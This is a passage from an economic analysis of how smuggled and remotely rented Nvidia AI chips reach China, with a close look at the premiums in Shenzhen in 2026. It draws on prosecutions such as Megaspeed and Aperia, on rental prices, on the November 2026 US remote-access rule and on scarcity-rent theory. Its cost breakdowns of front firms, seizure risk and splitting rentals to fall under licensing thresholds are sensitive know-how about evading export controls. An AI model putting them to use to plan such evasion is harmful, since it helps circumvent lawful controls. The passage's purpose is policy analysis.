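A company handling billions of dollars in hardware probably costs more than that. If it cost $160 million a year, the top of the model's interval, the overhead would be $6,400 per chip, or 13%, which is still small compared with the premiums in Shenzhen.

**Megaspeed**, a Singapore cloud company, reportedly bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, and Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list in June 2025. On November 16, 2026, the US government confirmed that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation, which is not a charge or a conviction.

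A week later the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List, the register of companies that need a license to receive US technology. It cited a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the rule does not state that diversion took place. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), and it has hired a US law firm to count its chips.

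Singapore's police concluded in February 2026 that they did not have enough evidence of an offense by Megaspeed's former chief executive. But in November, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore would continue to investigate the company, as The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026) reports. The case provides no evidence about price. If investigators eventually show that chips were diverted, Megaspeed's running costs per chip would be very low because it bought so many.

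**The Singapore fraud case** is the only one with figures for what intermediaries allegedly gained. Prosecutors allege that officers of the Aperia Group, three Singapore companies that bought servers from Dell, Supermicro and Asus, lied to these suppliers about who would use the servers. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), the chief executive allegedly put about S$38 million in criminal proceeds toward a house worth S$55 million and received about S$3.2 million in bank accounts. Two colleagues allegedly received about S$1 million each.

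In November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, a director of one company and chief operating officer of another. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that the two companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from one of the Aperia companies in 41 transactions. Five people and six companies now face charges, and no convictions have been reported.

The alleged benefits total S$38 million to S$43 million, depending on whether the bank deposits overlap with the money for the house. That is about US$29 million to US$33 million, or $32,000 to $37,000 for each of the 917 servers. At a price of $400,000 per server, this gives a very rough margin of 8% to 9%. The alleged benefits are also 8% to 9% of $390 million, the value early press reports gave for the transactions in the case.

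If each server held eight chips, the alleged gain was $4,000 to $4,600 per chip, seven or eight times the model's estimate of a front firm's running costs. The officers would then have done far better than break even. But some of the gain may have come from other servers, the companies may have earned profits that never reached the officers, and someone further along the chain may have added a second markup.

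The Singapore charges are for fraud and related offenses under local law, not for breaking US export rules. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam*, the minister said the authorities had assessed that the servers might contain items subject to US export controls, but did not know for certain.

Smaller cases provide purchase values but no markups. In Florida, prosecutors charged four people with using a Tampa company, registered as a realtor, to export chips to China. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) alleges that they exported 400 A100s and received more than $3.89 million from China. At the usual price of $10,000 each, the chips would cost $4 million, more than the known transfers. Investigators may have missed other payments, or the chips may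 have been secondhand. In a May 2026 overview, Fortune (2026) still described the scheme as an allegation.

In an earlier case, three people allegedly tried to order 750 servers, 600 of them containing restricted chips, for about $170 million in the name of companies in Thailand, The Daily Signal reports. The average price is about $227,000 per server, less than the $280,000 that eight H100s would cost at the model's price of $35,000 each. The servers may have held cheaper chips, but the price doesn't suggest a surcharge. Any markup would come later, when the intermediary sells to the hidden buyer.

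In the newest large case, federal agents arrested a California company owner on October 1, 2026. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announces his indictment for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China.

### Costs missing from the model

The model assumes that about 2% of chips are lost to inspectors, damage or theft on the way. Replacing those chips would alone cost more than the central premium for a front firm buying H100s, which is 1.6%. The model therefore seems to spread the running costs over slightly fewer chips without counting the purchase price of the lost chips. Including that price would raise the premium to 3.7%.

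The cost of the chips that a front firm keeps is a much larger omission. The model includes $940,000 a year for data center space and other hardware, but nothing for the AI chips. A firm that buys 8,000 chips and sends 80% of them to China keeps 1,600. With equal numbers of A100s and H100s, those cost $36 million, or 15 times the firm's annual running costs. The model also assumes that the firm earns no revenue. If the remaining chips earned nothing and had no resale value, they would add 25% to the cost of every chip sent to China, and the premium on an H100 would be about 27%.

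A front firm could recover much of this money by renting out the chips or selling them later. A firm with many genuine customers might recover all of it, so its data center would cost the hidden buyer nothing. The premium for using a front firm therefore depends heavily on how well its cloud business does, which the 2023 model leaves out.

Shell companies buy too little at a time to get bulk discounts. Grunewald and Aird say these discounts are probably substantial, but they measure their premiums against retail prices, so the lost discount comes on top of the expenses in the model.

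A front firm can also lose its business without a conviction. The Entity List rule requires a license to supply Megaspeed with anything subject to US export rules, and officials will review applications with a presumption of denial. A shell company has little to lose from a listing, but a firm with data centers and long-term customers may lose most of its value because it can no longer lawfully obtain new chips or many of the parts that keep old ones running.

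Each defendant in the Supermicro case faced up to 20 years in prison for conspiring to violate export controls, and up to five more on each of two other conspiracy counts. Hsu faced up to ten years. In Singapore, each fraud charge carries up to 20 years, and each money laundering charge carries up to ten years, a fine of up to S$500,000, or both. Actual sentences are usually well below these maximums, so they are a poor guide to what participants expect.

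Hao Global faced a maximum fine of twice its gross gain from the offense. Such a fine barely raises the break-even price, at least if a court counts only the gain over the cost of the hardware, because a seller who only breaks even has little gain. The fine matters more to sellers who charge market prices, but even for them, a 10% chance of the maximum fine costs only a fifth of the gain on average, and a shell company with no assets may never pay it.

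### An expected-loss example

The published cases do not provide a usable seizure rate. In the Hsu investigation, authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash, nearly a third of the $160 million in hardware that the defendants exported or tried to export. In Florida, authorities stopped two of four shipments. Investigators discovered both of these schemes, so the rate across the whole trade, including undiscovered schemes, must be lower.

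Suppose authorities seize 20% of all servers, which is a deliberately harsh assumption. If a group of shell companies buys 100 servers at $550,000 each, it spends $55 million and receives 80. The hardware cost of each server that arrives is then $687,500, or 25% more than the baseline price. In general, if authorities seize the goods after the smuggler has paid for them, a seizure rate of *s* raises the cost per delivered server by a fraction *s* / (1 − *s*).

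Running costs add another $37,600 for an eight-chip server, at the model's $4,700 per chip. The risk of prison is harder to price. If ten people each face a 10% chance of serving five years and want $1 million per expected year in prison, each would want $500,000. That is $5 million in total, or $62,500 for each server that arrives.

| Cost per delivered server | Amount | Share of baseline price |
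|---|---|---|
| Baseline price | $550,000 | 100% |
| Replacing seized servers | $137,500 | 25% |
| Running the shell companies | $37,600 | 7% |
| Compensation for prison risk | $62,500 | 11% |
| Break-even price | $787,600 | 143% |

Seizures account for more than half of the 43% break-even premium, and they are the only one of the three added costs that does not fall per server as the operation grows. If the same ten people delivered 800 servers at the same risk, the compensation for prison would fall to $6,250 per server, or about 1% of the baseline price, but replacing seized servers would still add 25%.

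The added cost depends heavily on the assumed seizure rate. Seizing 5% of servers adds about 5% to the hardware cost, 10% adds 11%, and 50% adds 100%. In late 2026, a delivered B300 server cost roughly four times the baseline price. Authorities would have to seize three of every four servers for seizures alone to justify that price.

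## What does renting from many cloud providers cost?

A developer who rents has no shipment for customs to seize, so almost all of the extra cost comes from the contracts. Splitting a large rental among many providers seems to add up to 30% to the hourly price. Giving up a multi-year contract as well roughly doubles the bill. Since November 2026, a US rule has also limited how much computing a data center can rent to Chinese companies before its chip suppliers need a license.

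### Hourly prices in late 2026

Cloud providers charge by the chip-hour, which is one accelerator for one hour. An on-demand customer pays the current rate and can leave at any time. Providers also sell spot capacity, which is cheap because they can take it back at short notice.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two H100 rental prices for mid-October. An index of transactions at neoclouds was $2.74 per chip-hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53 across 36 listings from 34 providers.

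Blackwell chips cost about three times as much. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the implied price on November 28 at $9.52 an hour for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300. The B300 cost 14% more than the B200 that day and, based on the weekly changes in the headline, about 27% more a week earlier, so the premium is not very stable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX, which rents out large data centers around Memphis, cut what it charges for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 an hour, close to the implied B300 price.

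The lowest listings are far cheaper. Marketplaces such as Vast.ai let people rent out their spare machines. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, which tracks marketplaces and ordinary clouds, has shown a B200 from $3.06 and a B300 from $3.51, about a third of the implied prices. Its lowest H100 price was 16 cents, which barely covers the electricity. Offers like these may be for a single machine that the owner can reclaim, so they are a poor guide to the price of 1,000 chips for three months.

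Prices for longer contracts are usually quoted per megawatt of data center power. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) collected them from company filings and investor presentations. CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, charged about $40 million per megawatt-year for contracts of three to six months signed in the third quarter. IREN, another neocloud, reported more than $20 million for recent three-year contracts and was discussing new ones at about $25 million. Prices for five-year contracts ranged from the $9.7 million that Microsoft pays IREN to the roughly $18.7 million that Nvidia pays it.

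Two SpaceX contracts can be used to convert these figures between megawatt-years and chip-hours. HSBC estimates that Anthropic and Google pay SpaceX $22 million to $50 million per megawatt-year, and Cape Fear Advisors calculates $5.27 and $11.46 per chip-hour for the same deals. If the two low figures correspond and the two high figures do too, a megawatt supports 480 to 500 chips. At 500 chips per megawatt, $1 million per megawatt-year equals about 23 cents per chip-hour.

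| Seller | Contract | Chip | Price per chip-hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest of 35+ providers | Lowest listing, including spot | B200 | $3.06 | GPUTable |
| Cheapest of 35+ providers | Lowest listing, including spot | B300 | $3.51 | GPUTable |
| Neoclouds | Transactions, mid-October | H100 | $2.74 | EconoTimes |
| 34 providers | Median advertised rate, mid-October | H100 | $3.53 | EconoTimes |
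| Whole market | Implied price, November 28 | B200 | $9.52 | EconoTimes |
| Whole market | Implied price, November 28 | B300 | $10.85 | EconoTimes |
| CoreWeave | 3–6 months | Blackwell, assumed | about $9.10 | Cape Fear Advisors, converted |
| IREN | 3 years | Blackwell, assumed | $4.60–5.70 | Cape Fear Advisors, converted |
| IREN and Nscale | 5 years or more | Blackwell, assumed | $2.20–4.30 | Cape Fear Advisors, converted |
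| Largest clouds | Average over all customers | Mixed | $3.90–4.10 | Cape Fear Advisors, converted |

The figure for the largest clouds is the least certain. It comes from HSBC's estimate that they earn $17 million to $18 million per megawatt-year, averaged over old and new chips and contracts of every length. A new customer renting B300s on demand from Amazon or Microsoft would probably pay far more. One-year contracts for new chips presumably cost between CoreWeave's price and IREN's three-year price.

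### How much a long contract saves

The gap between a large, long contract and many small, short ones is a first estimate of the premium for fragmentation. These prices allow four versions of it:

| Comparison | Small or short | Large or long | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100: advertised rate against transactions | $3.53 per hour | $2.74 per hour | 29% |
| Largest clouds' average revenue against Microsoft's price at IREN | $17–18 million per MW-year | $9.7 million | 75–86% |
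| 3–6 months against 3 years | $40 million per MW-year | $20–25 million | 60–100% |
| 3–6 months against 5 years or more | $40 million per MW-year | $9.7–18.7 million | 114–312% |

The H100 comparison comes closest to isolating the cost of splitting an order among providers. A developer who rents a modest number of chips from each of thirty providers will often pay the advertised rate, while a large customer negotiates. But 29% may be too high, because the index covers only neoclouds, the advertised sample may include more expensive sellers, and some small customers also negotiate.

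The second comparison is between wholesale and retail. Microsoft rents a whole site from IREN for five years, while Microsoft and the other largest clouds rent out capacity to many smaller customers for shorter periods. HSBC attributes the large clouds' higher revenue to these shorter contracts, the broad customer base and the general-purpose cloud services they sell alongside the chips. Some of the 75% to 86% therefore pays for software and support that a training run may not need.

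The 312% figure greatly overstates what a long contract saves, partly because rents have risen since Microsoft signed with IREN in November 2025. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, shows rental prices climbing through 2026, and CoreWeave told investors of an increase of about 25% across its chips in July. Microsoft is also an unusually safe customer, which probably lowered its price. Nvidia's five-year price is only slightly below IREN's three-year price, so most of the saving seems to come from committing for years rather than months.

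The best remaining estimate of the premium for giving up a three-year contract is 60% to 100%. It compares prices from the same summer, but two different companies charged them, and CoreWeave doesn't specify how it measures a megawatt. If CoreWeave counts all the power a site draws rather than only the part that reaches the computers, the gap between the prices is wider. That reading is less likely, because at IREN's ratio of 1.6 between the two measures, CoreWeave's price would be about $14.60 per chip-hour, well above the late-November market price.

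Prices vary almost as much between individual deals as between contract lengths. Anthropic and Google can both end their contracts with SpaceX on 90 days' notice after an initial period, yet one contract costs 2.17 times as much per chip-hour as the other. The discount for a longer contract can also disappear for old chips. CoreWeave renewed a contract for A100s for three years at about its usual one-year price.

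The premium depends on how the developer would have rented chips openly. A company that trains models all year would have signed a multi-year contract, so it loses the long-term discount when it splits its rentals into short ones. A company that needs chips for a single three-month run would pay the short-term price anyway, so fragmentation adds only the premium of 29% or less.

### Other costs of splitting a rental

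Suppose a developer needs 10,000 Blackwell chips for 90 days and rents 500 from each of 20 providers. An open developer with a three-year contract would pay about $5 per chip-hour, or $108 million for the 21.6 million chip-hours. At CoreWeave's short-term price, the same chip-hours would cost $197 million.

**Waiting for the last provider** could be the largest added cost. If the 20 contracts start on dates spread evenly over a month and training begins when the last chips arrive, the average chip sits idle for 15 days, which costs $33 million. A single large cluster also arrives in stages, so splitting the order causes only part of this cost. The developer could recover some of the value by running smaller experiments on the chips that arrive early.

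**Copying data** costs little when the data is text. Fifteen trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models train on) take up roughly 60 terabytes. Clouds usually charge for data that leaves but not for data that comes in. At 9 cents per gigabyte, a common list price, one copy costs $5,400 and 20 copies cost about $108,000. Twenty copies of a 10-petabyte video collection, however, would cost $10 million, or 9% of the open developer's bill, even at a bulk rate of 5 cents per gigabyte.

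Each provider requires its own contract, security review and technical setup, which take time from lawyers, engineers and managers. At an assumed $100,000 per provider, this work costs $2 million for 20 providers.

| Cost of the 90-day rental | Amount | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: three-year rate | $108 million | 100% |
| Higher rate on short contracts | $89 million | 83% |
| Idle chips before the start | $33 million | 30% |
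| Contracting | $2 million | 2% |
| Copying a text dataset | $0.1 million | 0.1% |
| Total | $232 million | 215% |

The premium in this example is 115%, and three-quarters of it comes from the hourly rate. The example leaves out the computing efficiency lost when training is spread over distant sites.

It also assumes that all 20 providers have the same chip. A developer who rents whatever is available may get H100s from one provider and B200s from another. If every chip gets the same amount of work, the B200s finish early and sit idle. If a B200 does the work of 2.5 H100s and the developer rents equal numbers of each, then for every pair of chips it pays for the capacity of 3.5 H100s but uses only 2, so useful capacity costs 75% more. Engineers can avoid much of this loss by giving faster chips more work, but that takes time and doesn't fix differences in memory or networking.

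Using only old chips avoids the mismatch and may save money. At advertised rates, 25,000 H100s cost about $88,000 an hour, while 10,000 Blackwell B300s, which have similar peak capacity, cost $108,500. The H100s use more electricity and need more networking, but the rent normally covers both.

A tenant without a well-known name may also have to pay more in advance. Cape Fear Advisors found that customers in IREN's recent contracts prepaid 45% to 55% of the cost of the chips, while Microsoft prepaid about a third. IREN borrowed at 9.0% to build for customers without investment-grade credit and at about 7.1% to build for Microsoft. The difference is about $840,000 per megawatt a year on a build cost of $44 million per megawatt, or roughly 4% of a three-year contract's price. The higher interest rate for weak credit therefore explains only a small part of the gap between Microsoft's rent and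 everyone else's. A shell company with no financial accounts to show might get no credit and have to pay the whole rent in advance.

Short contracts also expose a developer to price changes at each renewal. CoreWeave's 25% price increase in July would have added $49 million to the $197 million rent in the example. A tenant who renewed with SpaceX after it cut its rent to $11 would have saved money, so this is a risk rather than a regular cost.

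### What Chinese companies have paid

Chinese companies have rented accelerators at home and abroad, and until recently neither option was especially expensive. According to the Financial Times' 2024 comparison, an A100 rented for about 75 cents an hour in China and $1.25 in the United States.

By spring 2026, rents were no longer cheap. The Next Web's *Nvidia B300 servers sell for $1 million in China* (2026) puts short-term rents for a B300 server in China at up to 190,000 yuan a month, about $27,700. If the server runs around the clock, each chip costs about $4.75 an hour. Some of the demand came from companies that feared US sanctions if they owned the hardware, so they arranged to keep it off their books.

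Even the highest Chinese rent in April was within the range that IREN reported for three-year contracts a few months later. Unless US rents were far lower in April than in the summer, the premium on renting was smaller than the 86% premium on buying servers. The most likely reason is that owners were still renting out machines they had bought earlier for less. At 190,000 yuan a month, before electricity and staff, a server bought for 4 million yuan in late 2025 earns back its price in 21 months. One bought for 7 million in April takes 37 months, and would be two generations old by then.

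Rents based on old purchase prices can't stay low for long once the owner has to replace or add machines. A machine bought at the October asking price of 17 million yuan would have to rent for about 810,000 yuan a month, or $21 per chip-hour, to earn back its price in 21 months. That is nearly twice the implied US price for a B300 in late November. This rent is calculated rather than reported, and Chinese customers might refuse to pay it.

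By renting abroad, Chinese companies could use new chips without smuggling them. US export controls did not prohibit renting in itself, because BIS did not treat remote computing as an export. A Chinese developer could therefore rent openly from a data center in Malaysia, at a price that depended on the provider's costs and the length of the contract.

### The November 2026 remote-access rule

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts this route. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to bring remote access into line with the controls on shipping chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes a change that does not fully reverse BIS's earlier position on cloud services. The license requirement applies to the chips, so anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced accelerators needs a license if they know that a data center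 will use them to provide "significant" computing to certain customers.

Those customers are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Computing counts as significant above 12 million aggregate TPP. An H100 has 15,832 TPP, so the threshold is 758 H100s, or about 95 servers, consistent with the commonly used figure of 760. For B200s, the threshold is roughly 300 chips.

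The permitted capacity of 758 H100s is small for training. Running at 40% of peak 16-bit speed, these chips would need almost 13 months to reach the EU's notification threshold of 10^25 operations. They would need more than ten years to reach California's threshold of 10^26. Reaching 10^26 in three months would require about 43 times the permitted capacity.

The rule also adds up capacity across "linked data centers". According to Morrison Foerster, these are sites connected so they can pool their computing, divide work and keep copies of the same data, in effect running as one. The definition matters because sites that train one model together have to exchange data throughout the run. An operator with five small connected sites therefore can't assume that each has its own limit. It is less clear how BIS will treat sites with different owners, and the law firm lists how capacity is added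 up among the key issues for companies to raise before comments close on January 19, 2027.

The control can also apply to chips that a data center already owns. It covers a later change of use, such as when an operator begins to serve Chinese customers above the threshold, even if the operator took no part in the original export. Data centers that were already providing significant computing to these customers have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster adds that the rule contains contestable claims about the legality of some earlier rentals, so operators may also have to worry about past contracts.

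The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media companies (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). These systems choose which products or posts a user sees and use a great deal of computing. The Commerce Department said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion. Possible penalties include import restrictions and new licensing rules.

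### Nvidia's 51% requirement

Nvidia had reportedly set its own limit a couple of weeks before the rule. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, and Downing both report that the company wants foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. Because this is a supplier's condition, a provider that misses it breaks no export law, but it may lose access to the chips its business depends on.

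A provider with $100 million in other revenue could earn at most $96 million from Chinese customers. It would earn that much by renting them about 2,200 chips all year at $5 per chip-hour, or about 1,100 chips at $10. The higher price brings in the same Chinese revenue and leaves 1,100 more chips to rent to other customers. A provider that has reached the revenue limit therefore has a strong reason to charge Chinese customers more and serve fewer of them.

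A provider can make room for more Chinese business by finding other customers, which costs money if it has to offer them discounts. Each extra dollar of revenue from China requires $1.04 from elsewhere. If winning that $1.04 takes a 10% discount, the provider gives up about 12 cents, which it would want to recover from the Chinese customer.

### Large and small rentals under the limits

A rental far above 12 million TPP now needs a license somewhere in the supply chain, so its price reflects the chance that the license will be refused. The provider may also risk losing access to future chips. Suppose it expects $100 million in profit from chips it has yet to buy and sees a 10% chance that serving a Chinese customer will prevent it from buying them. It would want an extra $10 million to take that risk. That would add about 11% to a one-year rental of 1,000 B300s, worth $95 million at the late-November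 price. It would add only 1% to a rental of 10,000 chips, but the risk of refusal or discovery probably rises with size. If BIS grants no licenses, providers cannot lawfully offer large rentals at any price.

Small rentals remain lawful without a license under this part of the rule, but they may not stay cheap. The limit applies to the combined computing of all the covered companies, so Chinese customers at one site seem to share a single allowance, worth about $25 million a year in rent for B200s. Customers who can no longer rent thousands of chips may bid for these small amounts, which could push the price of the last few hundred chips at a site above the open-market price.

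Many large operators may decide that serving these customers isn't worthwhile. In a data center with 10,000 B200s, the unlicensed allowance is 3% of capacity, and the operator has to track the customers' ownership and usage. Smaller providers have more reason to accept them, but those that rely on Chinese customers are also the most likely to fail Nvidia's revenue test.

Developers without a parent company in China or another covered country face no such limit, but they may still pay for the checks. If a provider spends $50,000 investigating a new customer's owners and passes that on, it would add 6% to a one-month rental of 100 B300s and 0.5% to a one-year rental. A developer who splits its computing among 20 providers would pay for 20 investigations. Any such cost was hard to see in the market in the first weeks of the rule because there was a sudden surplus of chips and rents were falling,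 according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*.

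## Why are gray-market prices so far above the cost of smuggling?

In late 2026, a smuggled B300 server cost roughly four times the US price, although hiding the purchase probably added only a few percent to a few tens of percent to the seller's costs. Most of the difference seems to be scarcity rent, the part of a price that exceeds the seller's costs because something restricts supply. Too few servers were reaching China to meet demand, so sellers could charge what the most eager buyers would pay.

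### Splitting the price

The price of a smuggled server can be written as

P = B + H + L + R

where B is the baseline price, H the handling cost, L the payment for legal risk and R the scarcity rent. Handling covers staff, offices and shipping. The payment for legal risk covers replacing the servers that authorities seize and compensating people for the chance of prison. The table takes both from the earlier break-even example, which assumed that authorities seize 20% of servers, and uses a price of four times $550,000.

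| Part of the price | Amount per server | Share of the premium |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline price | $550,000 | – |
| Handling cost | $37,600 | 2% |
| Payment for legal risk | $200,000 | 12% |
| Scarcity rent | $1,412,400 | 86% |
| Total | $2,200,000 | 100% |

The scarcity rent is calculated as the remainder, so it includes any errors in the other lines. If buyers actually pay the September contract price without tax, about $1.36 million, rather than $2.2 million, the rent falls to about $570,000, or 71% of the premium. Keeping the price at $2.2 million but raising the seizure rate to 50% reduces the rent to 58% of the premium.

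Prices from late 2025 are a better check on costs than any model. Sellers would then deliver a B300 server for about $575,000, when the US price was around $500,000. Unless they bought well below that price, handling and legal risk together can't have cost them much more than $75,000 per server. At the lower US price of $400,000, the limit is $175,000. Costs would have had to grow about 10 to 22 times in a year to explain the late-2026 price on their own.

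### Risks and prices

Economists who study illegal drugs have a theory that explains very high prices without scarcity rent. Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman published it in 1986 as "Risks and Prices", and Caulkins and Reuter (2010) restate it and test it against 25 years of data in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*. In this theory, dealers pass on what enforcement costs them. They also charge for the risk of prison or violence, much as miners and deep-sea divers earn more than people who do similar work in safer places.

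Enforcement then works almost like a tax, because customers pay for replacing whatever the police seize, as with the servers in the break-even example.

Compensating smugglers for risk can add far more to a price than shipping does. In Caulkins and Reuter's breakdown of the retail price of cocaine in 1990, the wholesale price in Colombia accounts for 1%, compensation for the risk of prison for 24%, and compensation for physical risk for 33%. A courier would take a kilogram of a legal product from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, while the price of a kilogram of cocaine rose by about $13,500 on the same route. Because smugglers compete, Caulkins and Reuter treat this increase as a cost of prohibition rather than monopoly profit.

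This explanation fits servers poorly because each one is worth so much. Most of the earnings in the drug trade go to street dealers, who sell a few grams at a time, so compensation for their risk adds a lot to the price of each gram. The median cocaine retailer in Washington, DC, sold $3,600 worth of drugs a month in 1988. The $2.2 million price of one B300 server equals about 50 years of those sales, or nearly 20 after adjusting for inflation, so a modest percentage of that price can compensate a smuggler for a lot of risk.

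If there were no scarcity rent, the ten people in the break-even example would earn about $24 million per expected year in prison, not the $1 million the example assumed. Nobody knows the right figure, but $24 million is hard to believe when, a year earlier, smugglers were accepting a total margin of 15%.

The drug data also give little reason to expect tougher enforcement to quadruple a price. Between 1985 and 2005, a US cocaine seller's risk of prison plausibly rose more than fivefold, while the price of cocaine fell by 75%. *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?* (Pollack and Reuter, 2014) concludes that prohibition itself keeps prices far above what they would be in a legal market, but finds little evidence that raising the risk of arrest or seizure increases them further.

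### The rent from an import quota

The other account comes from trade economics. Krueger, in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), analyzed countries that limited imports by issuing licenses. When the permitted quantity is less than people want at the usual price, the domestic price rises until demand falls to that quantity. The importer's costs no longer determine the price, and anyone with a license can keep the difference between the two.

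These rents could be as large as the cost of the goods. In a sample of Turkish imports from 1968, the goods cost 1,443 million lira, including duties and landing charges, and sold for 3,568 million at wholesale. Krueger allowed wholesalers a generous 50% markup, which left 1,404 million lira as the value of the licenses, or 97% of the landed cost. In India, an official committee found that import licenses were worth 100% to 500% of their face value.

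A fixed quota also gains value over time. If imports stay constant while the economy grows, more money chases the same goods.

Brokers can obtain and deliver only so many smuggled servers at any moment, and until they can supply more, that limit affects the price as a quota would. The rent goes to whoever has a server in stock, not to the license holder who would get it under a quota.

Part of the premium also goes to waste. Krueger's main argument is that people spend time and money competing for rents, including by smuggling. The middlemen outside the Shenzhen hotel fit this description well, since they were all looking for servers to resell and few of them can have added any to the supply.

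The two accounts lead to different predictions:

| Change | Risks and prices | Import quota |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement tightens | Price rises by the added cost | Price rises if fewer servers get through, even if costs stay the same |
| Chinese demand rises | More smuggling at about the same price | Higher price for the same number of servers |
| US price rises | Price in China rises too | Price in China stays the same and the rent shrinks |

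In the risks-and-prices model, growing demand can make smuggling cheaper. Caulkins and Reuter cite Kleiman's idea of "enforcement swamping", in which enforcement grows more slowly than the market. If a drug market grows tenfold and enforcement only fivefold, the risk per kilogram halves.

### The rise after March 2026

By the end of April, the month after the Supermicro indictment, a B300 server in China cost about 7 million yuan, up from 4 million in late 2025. The four industry sources who spoke to Pan and colleagues said prices had been climbing since early in the year and rose sharply once the gray market came under pressure. They blamed the prosecution for the scarcity. In June, 快科技's *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, also attributed prices above 8 million yuan mainly to the US crackdown on transshipment, though it was relaying other media.

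Both accounts predict that prices rise when enforcement tightens, so the size of the rise matters more than its direction. A simple demand curve gives an idea of how much supply would have had to fall. If the quantity buyers want is proportional to P^(−*e*), where P is the price and *e* is the price elasticity of demand, a 1% price rise reduces that quantity by about *e* percent. The true elasticity is unknown, but if the demand curve did not shift, a rise from 4 million to 7 million yuan would require supply to fall by 24% if *e* is 0.5, by 43% if it is 1, and by 67% if it is 2.

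The alleged Supermicro channel was probably too small to explain the 75% price increase alone. The estimated 50,000 chips bought through it would be 8% of the smuggled computing capacity that Epoch AI estimates had reached China by the end of 2025 if they were H100s, and 19% if they were B200s. With an elasticity of 1, losing that much supply would raise the price by 9% to 23%. But the channel's share of recent deliveries may have been larger than its share of the total since 2022, and other brokers may have stopped selling when they saw the indictment.

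Demand was growing quickly in the same months. Pan and colleagues cite a Morgan Stanley note in which the Chinese developers MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen reported that their models processed up to six or seven times as many tokens in February and March as in December. So we can't use the timing to separate the effect of enforcement from that of demand. The timing does favor the quota account over the risks-and-prices account, under which a surge in demand should mostly have brought in more servers rather than raised prices.

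**Old servers** are the best evidence that scarcity, not the cost of smuggling, drove the increase. Many of the A100 servers in China had been there for years, and reselling them is legal, so their owners didn't have to smuggle them or risk US prosecution. Their price still tripled between late 2025 and June 2026 because buyers who couldn't get new servers wanted old ones.

The B300's price rose fastest between June and September. That increase is harder to tie to any single event, and some of it may come from comparing quotes with different delivery times.

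### After the November rule

The remote-access rule is a cleaner test than the March prosecution because it made it harder for Chinese companies to rent large amounts of computing abroad without changing how many chips existed. If Chinese prices were high because of a worldwide shortage, prices inside and outside China should have kept moving together after the rule.

Instead, chips became easier to find outside China, where sellers were offering thousands of B300s. Stan reports that, according to Jack Duhamel, president of the AI hardware marketplace GPU Mart, one seller gave the rule as its reason for selling. Data centers in Asia were also looking for American tenants. Ronit Jain, who runs Liquid Compute, a startup building an exchange for computing capacity, said providers there had excess capacity and were "trying to broker it into the US" (*Asia data centres sound out US clients to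 replace China demand*, The Business Times, 2026).

| B300 price | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server, asking price in China | $2.8 million (November 9) | $3.0–3.4 million (November 26 to December 3) | +7% to +21% |
| Rent in China | mid-November | early December | almost +10% |
| Rent per chip-hour, Liquid Compute index | $7.72 (end of October) | $7.19 (November 24) | −7% |

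Downing, Ferreira and 方 report the server prices, and 方 also reports the rise in Chinese rents. According to 方, customers who couldn't buy servers turned to renting inside China. One would expect this after a rule closed off much of the renting abroad.

Southeast Asia was badly placed to replace its Chinese tenants. Chinese firms dominate the rental market there, according to Garcia Herrero (2026) in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*. The Business Times puts the self-built share of the region's live data center capacity at only 16%. The share is 48% in the United States, where large cloud companies lead construction.

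The rental evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Jain said that rents had already begun to fall in October, before BIS announced the rule, and Jain's company has an interest in drawing attention to spare capacity. Liquid Compute tracks more than 200 data center companies, and its index is not specific to Asia (方 treats it as a US price). The market-wide implied price for a B300 was about $10.85 in late November, about 50% higher than Liquid Compute's figure, though the market-wide price was also falling.

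A server already cost $2.8 million in Shenzhen ten days before the rule took effect, so the rule also can't be the reason for that price. It may be why the price did not drop afterward, when thousands of the same chips came up for sale elsewhere.

A server that costs $550,000 to $680,000 in Malaysia or the United States sells for $3 million in Shenzhen. A gap of more than $2 million per server can persist only if something prevents most shipments into China. If traders could ship servers freely, they would buy them abroad and sell them in Shenzhen until the price difference barely covered freight. A shortage that affected everyone would raise prices in both places and leave the gap small. At these prices, every 1,000 B300s would be worth about $300 million more inside China than outside, and anyone who got them past the barrier could capture that difference, less the cost of smuggling.

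The surplus abroad may not last. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* reports that Nvidia told partners in Southeast Asia it was temporarily suspending shipments. Nvidia's then interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in mid-November that demand still far exceeded supply.

### Other explanations

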